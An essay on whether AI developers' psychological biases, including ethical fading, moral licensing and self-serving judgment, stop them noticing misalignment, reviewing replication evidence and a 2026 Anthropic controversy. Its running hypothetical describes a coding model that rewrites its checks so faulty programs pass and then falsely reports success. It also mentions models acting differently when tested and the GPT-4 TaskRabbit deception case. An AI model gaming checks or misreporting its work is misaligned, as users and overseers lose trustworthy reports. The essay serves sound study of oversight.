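# Can AI developers recognize misalignment in systems they sincerely believe are good?

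## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, also judge whether those models are safe to release. Most people doing this work believe they are building something good. Psychologists who study moral judgment have described several ways sincere people misread evidence about their own conduct. It is an open question whether developers misread evidence about their own AI systems in the same ways, and how often.

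Suppose a team has trained a model to write software and has found it helpful and honest in daily use. Before release, the team gives it 200 long programming tasks. In four of them, the model rewrites the automatic checks on its work so that a faulty program passes, then reports success. The team has to decide whether the test setup is at fault, the model has a bad habit that a small fix will remove, or the model has learned to aim at passing checks instead of doing the work.

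That last possibility would be misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend and would not approve. An alignment assessment is the set of tests and reviews a developer uses to judge whether a model is misaligned. A red team does part of this work. It consists of people or AI systems that try to provoke harmful or unintended behaviour before others encounter it. The developer reports the model's abilities, tests and known faults in a system card, which it publishes with the model. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in that argument. The four altered checks would be a defeater for any safety case that relies on the model's own progress reports.

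Developers' belief that a model behaves well can affect how they interpret the red team's findings, how they write the safety case and whether they release the model. The team's interpretation of the findings becomes evidence in the safety case, which then goes to executives. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that these executives may have limited technical background. A biased interpretation of the findings can therefore affect the release decision even if everyone after that point reasons well.

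### How a team can miss misalignment

An assessment's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model that really is misaligned, and it can be low when faults are rare. Even if the software team had seen no failures in its 200 tasks, the model might still fail 1.5% of the time, because a model with that failure rate would complete 200 tasks without a failure about one time in twenty. Over a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 15,000 failures. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can lower sensitivity further, because the model may then behave differently in tests than it does elsewhere.

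In other cases the team finds the evidence but explains it away. Someone reads the logs showing the four altered checks, and the team attributes them to an innocent cause without good grounds. Or the team recognizes the problem and proceeds anyway, perhaps because a rival is about to launch.

People show bias when they explain evidence away or override it. If a fault leaves no trace in the results, impartial reviewers would miss it too. In practice this distinction is less clear, because people also choose the tests. Barrett and colleagues give the example of developers who, through confirmation bias, measure a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to bring it out. The resulting report looks like an honest negative, even though bias led to the weak test.

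A team can discount a warning without being biased. Suppose an assessment flags 60% of misaligned models and mistakenly flags 10% of sound ones, and a team has good reason to put the chance of misalignment at 5%. Among 1,000 such models, the assessment would flag 30 of the 50 misaligned ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so a flag should raise the team's estimate from 5% to 24%. The same flag should raise an outsider's estimate from 50% to 86%, so the two would still disagree even though both reasoned correctly.

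A developer's calm reaction to an odd result does not by itself demonstrate bias. Better evidence would show that people's judgments change with their stake in the system even when the facts are the same. Evidence that people with a stake make more errors on cases where researchers already know the answer would be better still.

### Three kinds of bias in one release meeting

In ethical fading, people stop noticing the ethical side of a decision and treat it as a business or technical one. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, traced this to self-deception. They thought people deceive themselves more easily when they use euphemisms, slide gradually from small lapses to large ones, misjudge causes, or see the situation from their own point of view. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, add that people predict they will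 act on their values, focus on practical concerns when they decide, and later remember acting more ethically than they did.

Moral licensing is behaving less morally because one behaved well earlier. Someone who is careful in March and careless in June shows licensing only if the March conduct made the June conduct more likely.

Self-serving judgment is sincerely interpreting evidence, or judging what is fair, in a way that favors one's own interest or role. Rees and colleagues cite a finding that most people negotiating over scarce resources take more than others believe they deserve, without realizing it. Barrett and colleagues see a similar danger when developers write safety cases for their own systems. They distinguish reasoning to find an accurate answer from reasoning to reach a particular one, and they worry that a team whose job is to demonstrate safety will slip into the second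 kind.

At a hypothetical release meeting five days before launch, the software team's agenda lists the altered checks as "evaluation noise, 2%". The group spends ten minutes discussing whether a fix would delay the launch and whether customers would notice. Nobody lies, but most of the people there are no longer thinking about the ethics, and nobody asks whether it is acceptable to sell a product that gives its users false reports.

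One manager does see it. But she held a model back for six weeks last spring over a smaller fault, and in a case of licensing, she votes to release this one because she feels she has earned some latitude. The engineer who designed the model's training has read all four transcripts carefully and concluded that the task instructions were ambiguous. He sincerely believes this, but his error is self-serving judgment, because he would have called the same transcripts deception if they had come from a competitor's model.

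A researcher could distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Renaming the agenda item "false reports to users" should change the discussion for those who had lost sight of the ethical question, but make little difference to the manager, who was already considering it. She should vote differently if last spring's delay is removed from the scenario. The engineer's verdict should change if he reads the transcripts without knowing whose model produced them.

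*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an empirical study of developers, gives some support to the faded part of this scene. It found that developers typically approached responsibility as a financial, customer-relations or legal matter and less as an ethical one. But it does not establish that they had once considered the ethical question and then stopped, which fading in the strict sense requires.

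### Bias towards alarm

Researchers could also be biased towards finding misalignment. A safety researcher who discovers dangerous behaviour in a well-known model may gain a paper, press coverage and a reputation, while one who discovers nothing gains less. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for taking this bias seriously. Written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

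The researchers who taught apes to sign stood to win lasting scientific fame, and some raised the animals almost as their own children. They relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had shared their enthusiasm, but when he recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

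Summerfield and colleagues suggest that worry may bias AI safety research more than ambition does. Researchers who sincerely fear powerful AI, and who mostly belong to a small and close community, may over-interpret what they see as "rogue" behaviour. In one of their examples, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 describes the model trying to hire and deceive a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a check that keeps out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

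This argument rests on analogy and a reading of published methods, and Summerfield and colleagues did not measure anyone's bias. It still affects how to count errors, because if developers dismiss more warnings than outside researchers do, the developers may be too relaxed or the outsiders too alarmed, and we can't tell which from the difference alone. Both pressures can operate inside one company, since large developers employ safety researchers. Barrett and colleagues propose setting these biases against each other, as a court does with prosecution and defence. They argue that reviewers whose goal is to find flaws have their own biases, which should largely correct those of the developers. That seems right only if the reviewers have enough information and enough influence on the outcome to offset the developers.

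### Evidence from developers themselves

The most direct test would use a model in which researchers had planted a fault. They would give its test results to a group of developers, telling a random half that the model was their own company's and the rest that it was another company's, and compare how many in each half found the fault. They would also give the developers results from a sound model, to see how many reported a fault that wasn't there.

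Almost no experiments have tested AI developers directly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies, up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The studies covered fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn about workloads and management, but a poor way to find a bias the speaker is unaware of.

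One of the closest experiments is *Biased Programmers?* by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020). About 400 machine learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from biographical details. Roughly four in five of the engineers came from a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly gave some engineers sound training data and others unrepresentative data. Some of those with unrepresentative data were also reminded that algorithms can be biased, and some of the engineers who got this reminder received technical advice too. The researchers then compared the predictions with real scores.

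Poor data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions less scattered, and it barely reduced their bias. The experiment had the random assignment and known answers needed to answer the question. But it measured bias in the algorithms' output and did not test whether engineers could judge the safety of what they had built.

Other recent work studies related questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies sway human judges of debates with known correct answers, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses past exercises and controlled simulations to study how instructions frame a red team's work. Episodes at AI companies provide evidence from decisions with real stakes, but they lack a comparison because no one can rerun a release with a disinterested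 team in charge.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the experimental evidence on biased judgment therefore comes from other people doing other tasks, and researchers usually summarize it as an effect size. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

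The variant g corrects for small samples. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) estimated an average d of 0.31 across 91 studies with 7,397 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the licensing group would score above the control group's average for bad behaviour, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect. A shift of that size could matter over thousands of decisions but would be very hard to see in any one of them. It can't be converted into a probability that a given team will miss a misaligned model.

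Averages like this one can mislead because positive results are published more often than null ones, a pattern called publication bias. The 91 studies had about 81 participants each. With 40 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach roughly d = 0.45 to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. If the true effect were 0.31, every study of that size with a significant result in the expected direction would overstate it. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

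Preregistration guards against a related problem, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked. They file their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, so readers can check the paper against the plan. Replication means testing the same question again with new data. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, did this for claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers (49.3%) held up, meaning that the replication found a significant result with the original pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. For two groups of equal size, this is equivalent to d falling from about 0.5 to 0.2. It is useful to keep a possible drop of this size in mind when reading any single unrepeated study.

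Replications in which many laboratories follow one plan carry the most weight, but the older literature still has some value. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of estimate for 15 psychological effects. The averages from earlier studies were about three times as large as the replication estimates, but effects with larger averages also tended to be larger in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72.

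Publication bias did not seem to explain the whole gap. Lewis and colleagues discarded every significant result in the expected direction, and the average of the remaining results still exceeded the replication result for 62% of the effects they could analyse this way. They suspect that small differences in materials and participants explain some of the rest. If so, an effect measured in students could be weaker or stronger among AI developers.

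## Experiments on ethical fading

Tenbrunsel and Messick wrote in 2004 that the self-deception behind ethical fading leaves people falsely believing that they kept to their principles. They therefore expected ethics training to have limited effect. A course can teach people how to handle an ethical question, but they won't use what they learned if they think the question is only about a schedule.

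### Four routes to self-deception

Tenbrunsel and Messick described four routes to ethical fading, and the software team could take all of them. The simplest is euphemism. "Evaluation noise" and "false reports to users" can describe the same four transcripts, but the first suggests a measurement problem, which people can discuss without asking who gets hurt.

Gradual numbing, or the slippery slope, happens because people compare each new step with recent practice. Suppose the team accepts altered checks in 1% of tasks for one release, then tolerates a rate one-fifth higher with each new release. After ten more releases, the rate is above 6%. People who would have refused 6% at the start accept it because the previous rate was about 5%.

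Misjudging what caused a problem affects whom people hold responsible. A team can trace a false report to an ambiguous instruction, a careless user or the contractor who wrote the test. Any of these may have contributed, but the team makes an error if it stops there and doesn't count its own decision to release the model as a cause.

People are also limited by their own viewpoint. The engineers know what they meant the model to do, so they may find it hard to read a transcript the way a customer would, knowing only that the model reported success.

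The 2004 paper is theoretical and does not test these routes. The best-known experiments behind it, from 1999, examined a different trigger, a small penalty for doing wrong.

### A small fine for breaking an emissions agreement

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of how surveillance and penalties affect cooperation. Participants acted as managers in an industry that emitted toxic gases and decided whether to honour an agreement to limit emissions. In the main comparison, as described in *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011), the researchers told some participants that they would face a modest financial penalty for breaking the agreement and told others that they would face none.

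In the first two studies, participants who faced the penalty broke the agreement more often than those who didn't, although standard economics predicts that a penalty would increase compliance. When asked what type of decision they were making, 96% of participants chose business or ethical from options that also included legal, environmental and personal. The results of the second study suggested that a penalty made people more likely to see the decision as a business one.

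Tenbrunsel and Messick explained this in two steps, which they called signalling and processing. The penalty first signals whether the decision is a business or an ethical one. People then reason accordingly, and only those who see a business decision consider the size of the penalty. With no penalty, more people treat the agreement as an ethical matter and keep it without calculating. With a weak penalty, more people calculate and find that cheating pays. A strong penalty should restore cooperation, because the same calculation then favours compliance. The third study supported the processing step.

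Tenbrunsel later reported, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), that more than 94% of people who saw a decision as ethical behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw the same decision as business. If those rates held, and a penalty cut the share of people who saw the decision as ethical from 60% to 40%, cooperation would fall from 74% to 64%.

Tenbrunsel applied the idea to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had recommended postponing it, but managers at the contracting firm, asked to make a "management decision", approved the launch, and the shuttle broke apart. The example illustrates the theory but can't test it, because nobody knows what the managers would have decided if someone had described the choice differently.

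### Fines at day-care centres

In a field study, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that a small fine could backfire outside the laboratory too. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came after the four o'clock closing time, a teacher had to stay with the children. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly selected centres. Parents there paid 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late, on top of a monthly fee of about $380. The researchers removed the fine at the start of week 17.

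In the six centres with a fine, late arrivals averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine, 16 while it applied and 19 after it ended. In the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to 8.

Like the emissions experiments, this study found more of the unwanted behaviour when there was a small penalty for it. It has the advantage of measuring real conduct. But Gneezy and Rustichini did not ask parents how they saw the decision, and their data cannot separate the two explanations they offer. The first is that parents had avoided being late because they thought the teacher was doing them a favour, and once the favour had a price they felt free to buy it. That would resemble ethical fading. The second is that parents had avoided being late because the contract did not say what would happen to people who were often late, and they took the fine as a sign that nothing worse would follow.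 These parents would have learned something about the centre without changing their view of what they owed the teacher.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design in ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Late arrivals again rose at centres with a fine and stayed high after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had been late most often before the fine. This counts slightly against an explanation based on lost scruples, since punctual parents presumably had more scruples to lose, although they may also have had less need to come late.

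In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) independently tested the day-care result with an online survey about the same setting and a second survey about reporting income for tax. Contrary to the field study, fines reduced the misconduct in both surveys, and people returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. Metcalf and colleagues found very little evidence that fines displaced social motives. Participants described what they would do in an imagined situation, so the result does not overturn the field study. But it doesn't support the idea that a fine stops people from seeing the ethical side of a decision, and the evidence for the field result still comes only from the two researchers who first reported it.

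### Did people stop seeing the ethical question?

The emissions experiments do not show that participants stopped noticing the ethical question. A participant who picks "business" from a list may have noticed the ethical side too and judged it less important. Or a manager who has already decided to break the agreement may call it a business decision because that sounds better. The gap between 94% and 44% would appear in either case. Because the experiments assigned the penalty, they show that it changed what people did, but not that it did so by changing how they saw the decision.

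Penalties can also reduce cooperation even when people still see the decision as an ethical one. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, 2006) reports a series of studies in which sanctions undermined trust, which can lead to less cooperation. A manager who hears about a fine may infer that other firms plan to cheat. She could then break the agreement, knowing that pollution harms people, because she doesn't want her firm to be the only one paying to prevent it. Other evidence suggests that formal rules can strengthen moral feeling. *Environmental Policies Can Buttress Conservation Norms* (Nolan, 2016) found that under formal sanctions, people felt guiltier and disapproved more of others who did not cooperate.

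A better test is to change how people see the decision and then observe what they do. Earlier studies, including the emissions experiments, had mostly measured people's frames without manipulating them, so Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021) manipulated them in *It's Just Business*. They assigned 219 online participants to watch a technology company's advertisement about productivity at work, one about helping children communicate, one about everyday phone use, or no advertisement. Participants then divided an imaginary $87 with someone who knew only that the amount was between $5 and $90. The participants could lie to that person about the total.

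People who had seen the business advertisement understated the total by $15.25 on average, compared with $5.76 for those who had seen the one about helping children. This supports a causal effect of framing. People who saw no advertisement understated it by $16.09, about as much as the business group, so the ethical advertisement had made people more honest rather than the business one making them less honest. This suggests that many people do not initially consider the ethical question, but that a prompt can lead them to do so.

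The evidence has limits. The money was imaginary, and some participants may have guessed why they had just watched a film about doing good. A second study, which analyzed 179 students and used pictures instead of advertisements, found a difference in the same direction, but it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. *It's Just Business* also mentions earlier studies for the same project that its authors left out of the published paper. They had dropped one hypothesis after finding no support for it, but in later studies they could reduce or increase lying by changing how people thought about the decision, such as how much they considered the other person.

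### Losses and time pressure

Framing can affect honesty even when nobody mentions business or ethics. Kern and Chugh (2009), in *Bounded Ethicality*, described the same odds to people as either a 25% chance of gaining something or a 75% chance of losing it. In one experiment, 92 part-time business students negotiated the sale of a family property in pairs. The seller's family wanted a tasteful use for it, while the buyer's agent secretly represented a developer of high-rise hotels. When the instructions described the agent's commission as a possible loss, 65% of buyers' agents misrepresented the plans, compared with 33% when it was described as a possible gain.

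In another experiment, Kern and Chugh added time pressure. They asked 93 people to imagine selling a stereo before a trip and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to invent a rival offer. Among people told to answer quickly, the average was 5.46 with the loss wording and 3.88 with the gain wording, a gap of about one standard deviation. Among those told to think carefully, the wording made no significant difference. In a separate check with 162 people, those given no instruction about time answered almost as fast as those told to hurry, which suggests that people rarely slow down unless asked.

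Several other research groups have since also found that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to win an equal gain. The evidence that time pressure strengthens this effect is weaker. Each condition had only about 23 people, the result barely reached statistical significance, and a gap as large as one standard deviation would probably shrink in a bigger study. Kern and Chugh also did not ask whether participants had noticed an ethical issue, so hurried people may have overlooked it, or they may have seen it and given in to temptation.

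The findings are still relevant to the software team, which is meeting five days before a launch. If someone says the company has a 75% chance of losing its lead, the meeting combines the two conditions under which Kern and Chugh found people most willing to lie.

### What a release threshold might do

Suppose a company rule allows the sale of any model that alters its checks in at most 2% of test tasks. The team found four cases in 200, which is exactly 2%, so the model passes. Someone at the meeting might have asked about the harm to users if there were no rule, but the rule lets the group decide by checking only whether the model meets the standard.

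The signalling and processing account predicts this change. The number leads people to see the decision as one about compliance, so they focus on whether the result is above or below the limit. They have less reason to ask how many false reports users would receive, or to notice that four cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate as high as 5%.

The number can also become the goal. In Notre Dame Business' *Why Good People Do Bad Things*, Tenbrunsel gives the example of school tests that were meant to measure learning but led schools to teach to the test. Some teachers and administrators altered the tests to raise scores. The software team could do something similar in good faith by reclassifying one transcript as ambiguous, which would lower the rate to 1.5%.

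A threshold differs from the fines in these experiments because nobody pays a small sum to exceed it, and the emissions experiments found harm specifically from weak penalties. If people who see a decision as a matter of compliance respond to the strength of the sanction, a limit that reliably stops a launch should work even when nobody involved is thinking about ethics. The danger is greater when managers can easily waive the limit, or when a model passes despite a harm that the threshold doesn't measure.

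Researchers could test the prediction by giving developers the same transcripts with or without a pass mark. Before deciding, the developers would write down in their own words what the decision depends on. If the pass mark causes fading, fewer of the developers who see it should mention harm to users. Asking before the decision would rule out that they chose first and then described the decision to fit their choice.

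The case for thresholds is that they stop people from explaining harm away. Without a limit, the engineer who sincerely believes the instructions were ambiguous might persuade his colleagues to disregard all four transcripts. If the company has fixed the limit and the counting rules in advance, the four transcripts count, whatever he thinks of them. Preregistration constrains researchers in much the same way.

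A threshold can also move the ethical judgment to a time when no launch is at stake. The people who choose the 2% figure months earlier can ask how many false reports users should have to bear. If they ask it seriously, a later meeting that only checks compliance is carrying out their ethical decision. This works only for harms they foresaw. A limit on altered checks would not rule out a model that leaves the checks alone and deletes a customer's files.

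Thresholds may therefore protect a team against self-serving readings of the evidence while making ethical fading more likely. A company could keep most of that protection by using the threshold only to block releases. Exceeding the limit would stop a release, but if a model passed, someone would still have to state in writing what harm remained and why users should accept it. The experimental support for requiring this statement is modest, since it comes mainly from people who lied less about imaginary money after an ethical prompt.

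## Experiments on moral licensing

The manager who voted for release knew that users would get false reports, but her good record made that easier for her to accept. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) tested whether a good record can have this effect, and its three experiments brought moral licensing to prominence.

In the first experiment, two groups of Princeton undergraduates judged five statements about women as right or wrong. One group read blatantly sexist versions, such as "Most women are not really smart". The other read the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which made them harder to reject. A third group judged no statements. All the students then imagined running a small cement company and said whether a sales job that involved bargaining with foremen on building sites suited one gender better.

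Students who read the "most" versions rejected 4.15 of the five statements on average, compared with 2.49 for those who read the "some" versions. Men in the first group were then more willing to say the job suited a man. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, they averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had read the milder statements and 4.6 for men who had read none. Women's answers hardly differed between groups, which Monin and Miller had not predicted. To check whether merely reading sexist statements had caused the result, they asked 39 other men to rate how ambiguous the statements were instead of rejecting them, and found no such effect.

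In the second experiment, people who first had the chance to pick a woman or an African American for one job were more willing to favour a man or a white person for another. In the third, a good record made people more willing to voice a politically incorrect opinion, even when their audience didn't know about the record.

These experiments measured what people were willing to say. Monin and Miller thought some participants were voicing honest views they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Similarly, an engineer with a reputation for caution might feel freer to call a transcript harmless, and that judgment might be correct.

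### Credentials and credits

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) compares two psychological explanations of licensing. In one, the credentials account, a good record is evidence of good character and so changes how the next act looks. This should work when the next act is ambiguous and concerns the same kind of conduct. For example, rejecting sexist statements can make a later hiring preference look innocent, but it can't make theft look innocent.

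In the credits account, a good deed raises people's moral opinion of themselves, so they can then do something they know is wrong and still think well of themselves. The two acts need not be related. In later versions of this account, people hold back when the second act would make them look like hypocrites.

The manager saw the fault, so she was using credit, which would make her worse at acting on misalignment. A credential would have made her worse at recognizing it by changing how she read the four transcripts. She might have reasoned that a team careful enough to delay a model over a smaller fault would not have built a deceptive one, so the instructions must have been ambiguous.

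Most experiments can't distinguish between the two because they record only the second act. Ethan Meyers raised this problem in a peer review published with Chambers (2023), in *Revisiting moral licensing*. He doubted that Monin and Miller's second experiment had tested credentials, because they never asked whether participants with a good record interpreted the questionable act differently.

### How many people a study needs

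The average effect of d = 0.31 in the 2015 meta-analysis came mostly from small studies. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two equal groups, a 5% two-sided significance test and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A study needs about 163 people per group if d = 0.31 and about 484 if d = 0.18, because the number required is proportional to 1/d².

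The average study in the meta-analysis had only about 40 people per group, so it would detect an effect of 0.31 about 28% of the time and an effect of 0.18 about 12% of the time. The experiment on biased programmers had about 400 engineers, but even if the researchers had split them into just two groups, it would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18.

Small studies also leave more room for publication bias, which Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to correct for in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* They took the data from a second, larger meta-analysis, fixed errors (including an effect of about 0.5 entered as 3.2), and merged results that were not independent. This left 76 effects with an average of 0.27.

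Kuper and Bott's first method fits a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision. If small studies with weak results go unpublished, the remaining small studies will show larger effects, and the line will slope. Extending the line to zero imprecision estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, which was -0.05. The second method estimates how likely a nonsignificant result is to be published and corrects for the missing ones. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high, which would put the true average between no effect and a small one.

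### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

A year before the meta-analysis appeared, some of the same researchers failed to reproduce a well-known licensing result from 2009. In the original experiments, people wrote a story about themselves using either flattering or neutral words. Those who used flattering words then pledged less to charity, or said they would run the pollution filters at an imaginary factory less often. The effect sizes were about 0.6, but each group had only 14 to 17 people.

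*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) repeated this with 105 and 150 students in the Netherlands and 940 people online in the United States. None of the three studies found licensing. Pooled with the original experiments, they gave an average effect of 0.07 (95% confidence interval -0.20 to 0.35). Around half of the participants had ignored the instruction to write about their own traits, but those who followed it showed no licensing either. Writing kind words about oneself is also a poor substitute for a good deed, and Blanken and colleagues concluded that this method was unlikely to produce licensing.

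Attempts to replicate Monin and Miller's findings have had mixed results. Kuper and Bott cite a multi-laboratory replication with 3,134 participants that found licensing. However, the effect size was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original according to Ferguson and colleagues.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the second experiment, on hiring, with 932 people in the United States. Reviewers had approved their plan before they collected any data. When the later choice concerned ethnicity, the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08. When it concerned gender, the effect was reversed, between -0.38 and -0.50, so people who had first had the chance to hire a woman were less inclined to favour a man. Attitudes to such questions may have changed since 2001, in which case the new result is weaker evidence against the original finding.

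In the presentation *Moral Licensing*, Kristin Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues reported replications of experiments chosen at random, which avoided the problem of choosing which famous study to repeat. Donnelly's team started from 224 articles, kept the experiments it could run online, and repeated a sample of them with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Of the 25 findings tested, 73% had originally shown licensing and 4% had shown consistency, in which one good act leads to another. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed neither.

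The null results are weaker evidence against moral licensing than they look. If an original study had 81 participants, its replication would have had about 200 and would still have detected an effect of 0.18 only a quarter of the time. The five findings of consistency are harder to explain, because a significant result in the opposite direction would almost never occur if good deeds always had a small licensing effect. More probably, a good deed leads to worse behaviour in some situations and better behaviour in others. Donnelly and colleagues ran all their experiments online, so they could not test situations in which people meet face to face.

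Ferguson and colleagues looked for those situations in 217 effects from studies with 31,242 participants. They criticized earlier meta-analyses for including only studies whose authors expected licensing, which left out much of the evidence for consistency. In their analysis, a good deed reliably led to licensing only when researchers then measured bad behaviour, such as cheating (g = 0.25). It reliably led to consistency, in the form of more help, only when people agreed to a small request to help and then received a larger one (g = 0.44). Existing theories had not predicted this pattern.

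It is unclear which result applies to the software team. If releasing the model means harming users, the decision resembles those in the studies of bad behaviour, and last spring's delay could make release more likely. But if the team sees the decision as a request for a longer delay than the one it accepted before, it resembles those in the studies of requests, and the earlier delay could make the team more likely to accept another.

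### Licensing in front of an audience

The best recent evidence suggests that licensing depends on whether anyone is watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Before the analysis, they predicted that licensing would be stronger when other people could observe participants, on the theory that a good record protects a person's reputation.

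| | Average effect (g) | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Observed participants | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Unobserved participants | 0.13 | -0.01 |

After the correction, the data from observed participants were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it doesn't. The ratio was roughly reversed for unobserved participants. Rotella and colleagues argue that this difference explains why many online replications failed.

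However, this comparison is between experiments, and those with an audience may differ from the rest in other ways. Studies that directly varied whether acts were public or private disagree. Ferguson and colleagues describe one in which licensing appeared only when both acts were public, and another in which it appeared only when the second act was private. Monin and Miller's third experiment also counts against a simple reputational explanation, because its audience did not know about the earlier good behaviour.

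If Rotella and colleagues are right, companies known for safety work have reason to worry about moral licensing. Journalists, customers and officials watch them closely, and a company that has publicly shown restraint can expect some of these people to give its next questionable decision the benefit of the doubt. But critics looking for hypocrisy are watching too, and the credits account predicts that people hold back when they risk looking like hypocrites. The experiments also study individuals, who usually make the second choice soon after the first, so they don't show how a company behaves over months.

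Licensing may affect what a company is willing to announce and defend more than whether its staff notice that a model is misaligned. An engineer who works alone reading transcripts is closer to the unobserved participants, for whom the corrected effect was zero.

### Amodei's list of costly decisions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a natural place to look for moral licensing. Gold (2026) writes in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that it has long been seen as the leading AI company promoting safety. In October 2026, the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said in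 a statement that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, found Anthropic's response inadequate and asked what kind of company it was. He listed nine of its actions from the past year, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They included deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on faster AI research, and a new safety policy without the old commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. The list also included the draft bill and a letter to Congress, later walked back, that attributed hacking by Claude to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

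Calvin also argued that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have taken them as proof that OpenAI put profit ahead of humanity, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*, 2026). His test is much like the comparison between a company's own model and a competitor's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on October 21 by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei also cited strict biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law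 SB 53, and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China.

He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it is among the leaders, so some of what Calvin criticized followed from a strategy the company had held for years. He called the first items on the list ordinary business and defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, the draft bill and a remark about needing to stay in first place, and he took responsibility for them.

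Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had required Anthropic to give up a good deal, and he did not think any of them was a scheme. But he thought other legitimate considerations had compelled the company to make several of them. He had also written that Anthropic still did not understand, or would not acknowledge, the central problem with the draft bill.

Calvin and Amodei were arguing about the company's priorities. A record of costly decisions is relevant evidence about those, but it can't settle whether licensing occurred. If holding back Mythos made Anthropic's leaders more comfortable with a weak bill, the record would contain a costly delay followed by a weak bill. It would contain the same events if the same commitment to safety led to the delay and to most of the company's other choices, and the bill was a mistake its leaders would have made anyway.

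Amodei's emphasis on cost slightly favours the second explanation. Several theories predict that people who sacrifice something to do good will act consistently afterwards, because they conclude from the sacrifice that they really hold the value. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found this, but they say researchers don't yet understand when good deeds lead to licensing and when they lead to consistency.

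### What data would separate licensing from commitment

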